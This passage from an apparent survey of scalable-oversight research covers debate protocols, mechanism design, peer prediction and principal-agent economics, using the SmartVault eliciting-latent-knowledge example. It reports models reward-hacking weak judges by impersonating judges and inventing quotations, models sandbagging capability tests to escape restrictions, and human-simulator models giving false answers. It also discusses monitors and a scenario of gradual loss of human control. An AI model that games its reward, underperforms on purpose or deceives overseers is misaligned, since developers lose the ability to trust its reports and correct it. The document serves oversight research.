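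Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If Alice hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

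An honest Alice can win only under two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to make the claim "most studies find the drug effective" false, so the claim has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100. Bob can defeat even a correct proof of that kind by doubting every step slightly.

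The protocol gives up unstable arguments, including true ones, in exchange for safety. Even when an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, though mistakes on individual questions are still possible. Bob doesn't need much more computing power than Alice has, but the amount he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes that last limitation. In its version, Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one of her subclaims at random. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies are favourable when most are not, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so a random pick from those will expose the lie at least a quarter of the time. Honesty is therefore the best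 strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box. To handle fragile arguments more efficiently, researchers would have to assume something about how people's judgments relate to one another.

### Tests with weaker judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges that saw the whole problem and the proposed solution but were weaker models than the debaters. They note that in reading-comprehension debates before 2025, some of the benefit apparently came from debaters quoting a passage that the judge couldn't see. In their experiments, one debater proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. For comparison, the proposer also defended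 its solution with no critic present.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant change. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the other two pairs. The judge in one of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the first critique in any pair.

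The gap in ability between judge and debater was sometimes large. In one successful pair, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles alone and the debater 62.5%. But each puzzle comes with worked examples, and a judge that couldn't have found the rule can still test a proposed one against them. The result is therefore encouraging for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Those models had not trained against their judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used correct answers only to measure results. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behaviour called reward hacking. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions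 contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

When the same model also trained as the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the small gain in accuracy, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

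Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A single critique protected this judge less well, but allowing the proposer a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of the stronger judge with one critique. When no rebuttal followed, the critic routinely invented quotations against the weakened judge. In earlier runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every debate. A 150-word limit fixed this but also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

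People have different weaknesses as judges. In experiments with 507 people, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. When groups voted after reading the debates, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

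Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The human participants improved, but they mainly lacked facts, which the debaters could supply, so this was more like the digit experiment than a test of whether debate can make up for weaker reasoning. The 57.6% result is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

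Skilful presentation can also help the wrong side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or early framing of the evidence, which moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, although training selects for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

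The gains therefore persist for some less capable judges, at least on code, puzzles and mathematics, where a judge can check a specific objection. Irving and colleagues expected that above some threshold of competence, the judge would stop being the main limitation. Nobody has found that threshold for the open-ended questions on which overseers would most need help.

### Knowledge that neither debater can explain

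Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something by reasoning through it in steps from knowing it by learning patterns from many examples. In a debate, the judge checks the steps, but an experienced physicist may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify in a reasonable time. A model that has learned from more data than any person could read may know a great deal in this way.

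Kenton and colleagues found a related difficulty even in mathematics. Using the correct answers, they trained the critic either to classify solutions as right or wrong or to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It learned to classify solutions accurately but improved only slowly at convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. One debater might then know for certain that the other was lying, but the judge would still have only that debater's word for it.

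Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has learned from millions of recordings that a certain kind of plan ends in theft, using concepts that have no human equivalent. This ontology mismatch led ARC to expect that even successful debate would leave ELK unsolved. Alice says the diamond is safe. Bob says it isn't, but can explain only that plans like this one tend to end badly. A good track record would make Bob more believable, but people can compile one only from thefts they eventually discovered. The judge has only the predicted footage to go on, and it shows a diamond on the pedestal. Alice wins, and training rewards the same answer a human simulator would have given.

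## How far the economics of principals and agents applies

Debate is one way to reward models so that honesty is their best strategy. Economists study the general problem as mechanism design, in which a principal who lacks some information sets the rules and rewards in advance, and the agent then does whatever suits it best under them.

In the standard model, the agent has its preferences before the contract begins, and the contract doesn't change them. The principal knows which actions the agent could take, even if it can't see which one the agent chose. Both sides can rely on a court to enforce the agreed rewards, and both understand the agent's reports in the same way. The shop owner and the night guard fit this fairly well. The guard wanted money and sleep before taking the job, the owner knows what a guard might do on shift, the law protects the guard's wages, and both know what "the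 back lock is broken" means.

A principal could seek an agent's private information in many ways, such as tests, interviews or a choice of contracts. The revelation principle makes the search for the best scheme manageable. Any outcome the principal can reach with a complicated scheme can also be reached with a simple one, in which the principal asks for the information directly and the agent does best by telling the truth.

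The proof changes the rules so that an honest agent gets the outcome it would have gotten by lying. Suppose a model that could score 90 on a capability test would deliberately score 60, because developers give wider permissions to models that score 60. The developers could instead promise a model scoring 90 the permissions that a model scoring 60 now gets. The model then has no reason to hide its ability, and it ends up with the same permissions as before. But the developers learn the true score only by giving up the restrictions they wanted to base on it.

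### Rewards for a model with unknown motives

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend the revelation principle to AI systems whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. They assume that a model can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but can't fake a capability it lacks. Because the model acts after it reports, the rules also have to stop it from lying in its report and then disobeying.

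In their simplest examples, the state of the world, θ, and the AI's action, *a*, are both numbers. The human wants the action to equal the state, while the AI wants it to be off by a fixed bias, *b*:

human's payoff = −(*a* − θ)²

AI's payoff = −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

Suppose the state is 0.4 and the bias is 0.3. Without correction, the AI picks 0.7, and the human loses 0.3², or 0.09. If the designer adds a reward of −2*ba*, which is −0.6*a* here and penalizes larger actions, the AI's best choice falls to 0.4 and the human loses nothing. The same penalty corrects the AI's choice in every state, so the human benefits from what the AI knows even though the designer doesn't need to know the state and the AI doesn't have to report it.

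But the designer does need to know the bias. A designer who guesses 0.1 will set the reward at −0.2*a*. The AI then picks 0.6, and the human loses 0.04.

A second AI might be able to tell the designer the stronger model's bias. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can diagnose this bias but doesn't know the state θ, and may be biased itself. If a monitor with a bias of 0.1 could choose any reward, it would steer the stronger model to θ + 0.1. The designer can prevent this by offering the monitor a fixed menu, with one reward schedule for each bias it might report. Each schedule includes bait, a payment for a wildly wrong action such as 1.8 when the state is always between 0 and 1. The stronger model takes this bait only if the monitor has understated the model's bias and the state is high. A second bait, for an action below 0, guards against overstatement.

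If the monitor in this example reports a bias of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it gets the action that minimizes its loss in states up to 0.9, but above that the stronger model's action jumps to 1.8. If all states are equally likely, the monitor's expected loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.056, so it does better by reporting honestly. The scheme works for any monitor whose bias is below a known limit, but it requires the monitor to diagnose the stronger model's bias exactly.

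### When a capable model poses as a weaker one

Developers often use a model's scores on capability tests to decide how much to let it do, which could give the model a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models sandbagged after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or unlearning.

In their sandbagging example, the designer caps the AI's actions according to the capability it demonstrates. A tight cap limits how far a biased AI can overshoot, but also stops it from responding to high states. If all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best cap for a model of known capability *c* and bias *b* is *c* or 1 − *b*, whichever is smaller. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical pairs of models. In each pair, the weak model can take actions up to 0.8 and the strong model up to 1.

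| Hypothetical pair | Weak model's bias | Its best cap | Strong model's bias | Its best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model less biased | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Strong model more biased | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first pair, the strong model has no incentive to sandbag, because posing as the weak one would lower its own cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The weak model would benefit from the higher cap but can't pass the harder test. The designer therefore does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

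In the second pair, the designer wants to cap the strong model at 0.6, but that model can fail the test on purpose and get a cap of 0.8. The designer's best option is to give both models the same cap, about 0.71 if they are equally likely, which requires no testing. This is discouraging because people who expect more capable models to be more misaligned have the most reason to want restrictions based on scores. However, the result applies to models that anticipate how developers will use the scores. Testing a model that tries its best would still be informative.

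### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction is a family of methods that economists developed for cases where nobody can check the truth. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

Several participant models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, *A*ₜ, and then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer, *A*ₛ. The participant who gave *A*ₛ earns

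score = log P(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log P(*A*ₜ)

and its final score is the average over all pairings. If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.92. If the estimate falls to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The method relies on informed answers being better predictors, even of other people's mistakes. A good chess player can often guess which wrong move a beginner will make, but the beginner can't predict the good player's move.

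Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer in each pair. They drew on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure results. The expert had 135 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion weights. In separate tests, language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100-fold.

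The theory behind this assumes that participants and experts share prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately, provided that both groups are large and their beliefs come from the same population. The proofs don't cover collusion. Bergemann and colleagues have a version that doesn't require shared beliefs, but its designer has to know what each type of model believes about the others and be able to offer rewards of any size at no cost.

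These guarantees might not help with the SmartVault. If all the participants were human simulators, they would all say that the diamond was safe, and each answer would help an unsure expert predict the others. A single direct translator that reported the theft would make the expert's predictions worse and get a low score. Copies of one model could all be human simulators without agreeing to collude, because they had the same training. The training experiment didn't test this possibility, since only one of its four participants had instructions to deceive.

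### Would smarter agents cost their principals more?

Economists have long studied how much principals lose by delegating. Part of the loss is agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the minimum it would accept for the job. The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to criticise a scenario described by Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, some come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control of the future.

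In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that agency losses probably grow roughly in proportion to the activity delegated. Suppose delegation produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 10 to the agent. If more capable agents double both numbers, the principal keeps 180 instead of 90. Hanson sees no support for the idea that smarter agents would take so much more that people end up worse off than before, let alone catastrophically worse off.

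Christiano does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and later use them to gain influence. Agency models measure what the agent gains from the job, but not what it does with those gains. If a shop overpays its guard, and the guard saves the extra money and uses it to drive the shop out of business, the model counts only the extra pay.

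The literature is even less useful for understanding accidents in which an AI does something its designers never thought of. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such accidents. Economists can add an unknown action to a model, but then the result follows almost directly from what they assume about that action. Few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and small changes in the assumptions can completely change the best contract.

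Enforcement is a further difficulty, since a powerful enough AI might ignore the courts. People would presumably stop using AI systems that broke their agreements, but only if they noticed in time. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off, on average, with smarter advisers. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that advisers sometimes depose monarchs, a kind of agency failure that economists rarely list. Such cases don't settle the matter, as people discussing the post recognised. The relevant evidence would be whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones.

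Hanson answers that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if leaving it out missed a large share of real agency problems. He also notes that agents don't earn huge extra rents in the existing models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the literature is irrelevant, but it is less convincing for the transistor attack on the vault's camera. An employer who doesn't know an accountant's tricks can hire another accountant who does, whereas the vault's overseers may have no one to hire because there may be nobody who knows about the transistors.

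### Incentives and monitoring in practice

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for this problem will work on AI agents. Profit-sharing and fines work on people because people care about money, which an AI agent may not. Developers could try to make it care, but an AI with its own finances to protect would have the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Kolt adds that many AI failures come from a lack of competence, which better incentives don't fix.

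Monitoring is hard because AI agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and because people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways.

Kolt also discusses the legal duty of human agents to tell their principals important facts that the agents know or should know. A similar duty for AI agents sounds reasonable, but it is unclear how a court would establish what an AI system "knows". Proving a breach would require much of what researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are trying to provide.

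Kolt's objection about money matters less during training. The reward there is a number that determines how gradient descent changes the weights, so it doesn't have to be something the model wants.

### Where hidden knowledge strains the analogy

That use of reward creates a different problem for the economic approach. In the quadratic example, the designer adds a reward to preferences the AI already has, and the calculation shows what an agent with a bias of 0.3 will do in response. But training on that reward could change the bias itself, and the calculation can't show whether training would remove the bias or produce a model that picks 0.4 only when the charge applies.

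Bergemann and colleagues recognise that AI preferences emerge from training in ways developers don't fully understand, and that a model can learn to misreport without strategic reasoning. Developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, so the misbehaviour that remains tends to be the kind they can't detect.

Unlike employers, AI overseers can look inside the agent, though they can't read most of what they find there. Bergemann and colleagues include interpretability in their theory, but define it as how certain the designer is about the model's bias. If the designer is sure that the bias is 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the best cap falls to 1 − √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.64. A designer could have full interpretability in this sense, and so know the bias exactly, but still be unable to tell from the activations whether the diamond is in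 the vault.

The revelation principle also assumes that the mechanism responds correctly to any description an agent gives of its private information, however complicated. Real overseers need a report they can understand. Because of ontology mismatch, a predictor's knowledge of the vault may have no accurate description in human terms, and no reward can elicit a report that the available language can't express.

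The human simulator is an even more awkward case, because it gives false answers without any private interest in the outcome. Suppose the state is 0.4 but people looking at the evidence would conclude that it is 0.7. The simulator answers 0.7, as an AI with a bias of 0.3 would, and the charge of −0.6*a* would bring its answer down to 0.4. But if people correctly judge the state to be 0.4, the same charge moves the simulator's answer from 0.4 to 0.1, and the human loses 0.09. No fixed correction will remove the simulator's error, because the error depends on what people get wrong.

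Economists can reasonably reply that they often treat preferences as a summary of consistent behaviour, without claiming anything about what is inside the agent. Bergemann and colleagues say AI preferences can be read the same way, and cite evidence that language models' choices often pass standard tests of consistency and become more coherent as models grow. On this view, a human simulator prefers answers that match what people believe. Because the general theory allows preferences of any form, economists can include what people believe in the state and treat the simulator and the translator as two types of agent.

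But a summary of behaviour is only as informative as the behaviour it is based on. The simulator and the translator have identical records on questions that people can label correctly. The designer would need a reward that distinguishes them, but a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. When tampering is undetectable, an overseer can see the footage and hear the answer "stolen", but can't check whether the answer is true. A bonus for that answer would go both to a translator that reports a real theft and to a model that raises a false alarm over identical footage.
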